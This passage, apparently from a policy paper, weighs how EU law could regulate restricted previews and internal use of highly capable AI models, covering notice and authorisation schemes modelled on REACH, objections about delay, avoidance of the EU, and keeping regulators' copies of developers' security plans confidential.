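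Kwon and Casper point out that the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. It would therefore stop a partner preview in cases 3 to 5, but it could not stop internal use. The department would also have to know about a developer before it could ask it for anything.

The EU could go further and require permission for any model with a listed ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks without human help. The developer would apply before using the model widely internally or releasing it for the first time, and would submit its test results and security plan. The AI Office would decide within a fixed period and could attach conditions. It would have to give reasons that a court could review. The AI Act contains no such procedure, and guidelines could not create one.

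Under REACH, a company that has given notice of its research with a substance may still need authorisation if the substance is on the authorisation list. A similar rule for AI would require only a notice for most restricted previews, and permission as well for the few most dangerous models. The AI Office should set the tests that determine which models need permission. OpenAI decides for itself when a model is "critical" for cybersecurity, and it would have a reason to avoid that rating if the rating triggered a licence requirement.

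Delay is the most serious objection. While officials review an application, defenders cannot use the model to look for flaws like the one Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, and attackers may get a comparable model elsewhere. The AI Office might also lack the staff to decide quickly.

The law could meet much of this objection by letting a small group of defenders start using the model under the notice procedure while the AI Office considers the application for wider release. Few models would be on the list at any time, so a modest team could handle them. Requiring permission to train a model, as in case 1, would be much harder to justify, because neither the developer nor the AI Office can be sure before training what the model will be able to do.

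### Caution, avoidance and leaks

One objection to several of these proposals is that they punish caution. Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview to everyone and chose not to. If the law required extra paperwork only for restricted releases, the next developer might decide that a general release, or complete secrecy, was less trouble.

Duties that depend on compute or capability avoid this problem because they apply whether or not the developer releases the model. The REACH approach goes further and makes a restricted release slightly easier than a general one. The present law arguably has the opposite problem, since a developer can avoid most of the Act's duties by keeping a model in-house in California.

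Delaney and colleagues expect that companies may also become reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, for fear of helping their competitors. A law that exempted withheld models to reward caution would also exempt models withheld to protect a competitive position, and regulators could not easily tell the two motives apart.

Developers might also avoid the EU by barring European staff from internal models and prohibiting European use in their contracts with partners. European hospitals and banks would then lose the models' protection while remaining exposed to attacks. This objection is strongest against the fair-access duty and prior authorisation, which could delay a developer and reduce its control over its product. It is weaker against a short notice, which a company can prepare in a few days from figures it already has.

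Legislators could reduce a company's incentive to leave Europe by tying the duties to its other sales there. Kwon and Casper mention one possible sanction, restricting a company's external releases until it shows that its internal models comply. To escape the rules, a developer would then have to give up its European customers rather than just exclude Europeans from one preview. The risk for the EU is that a company that did leave would take its public models with it.

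Kwon and Casper accept that developers have good reason to fear that secrets shared with regulators will reach competitors through a security breach or a freedom of information request. They answer that banking, nuclear and pharmaceutical regulators already handle sensitive commercial information under confidentiality rules. Article 9 of REACH likewise requires officials to keep the whole notice confidential, including the list of customers.

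These precedents are more reassuring about trade secrets than about security. A leaked chemical formula may cost a company money, but a leaked report on how a laboratory guards its model weights could help someone steal them. If the AI Office held such reports from every leading developer, it would become an attractive target, so it should hold only what each task requires. Developers can send it a compute estimate and a list of partners, but officials can visit a company's premises to read the details of its defences against insiders, as Illinois allows auditors to do.
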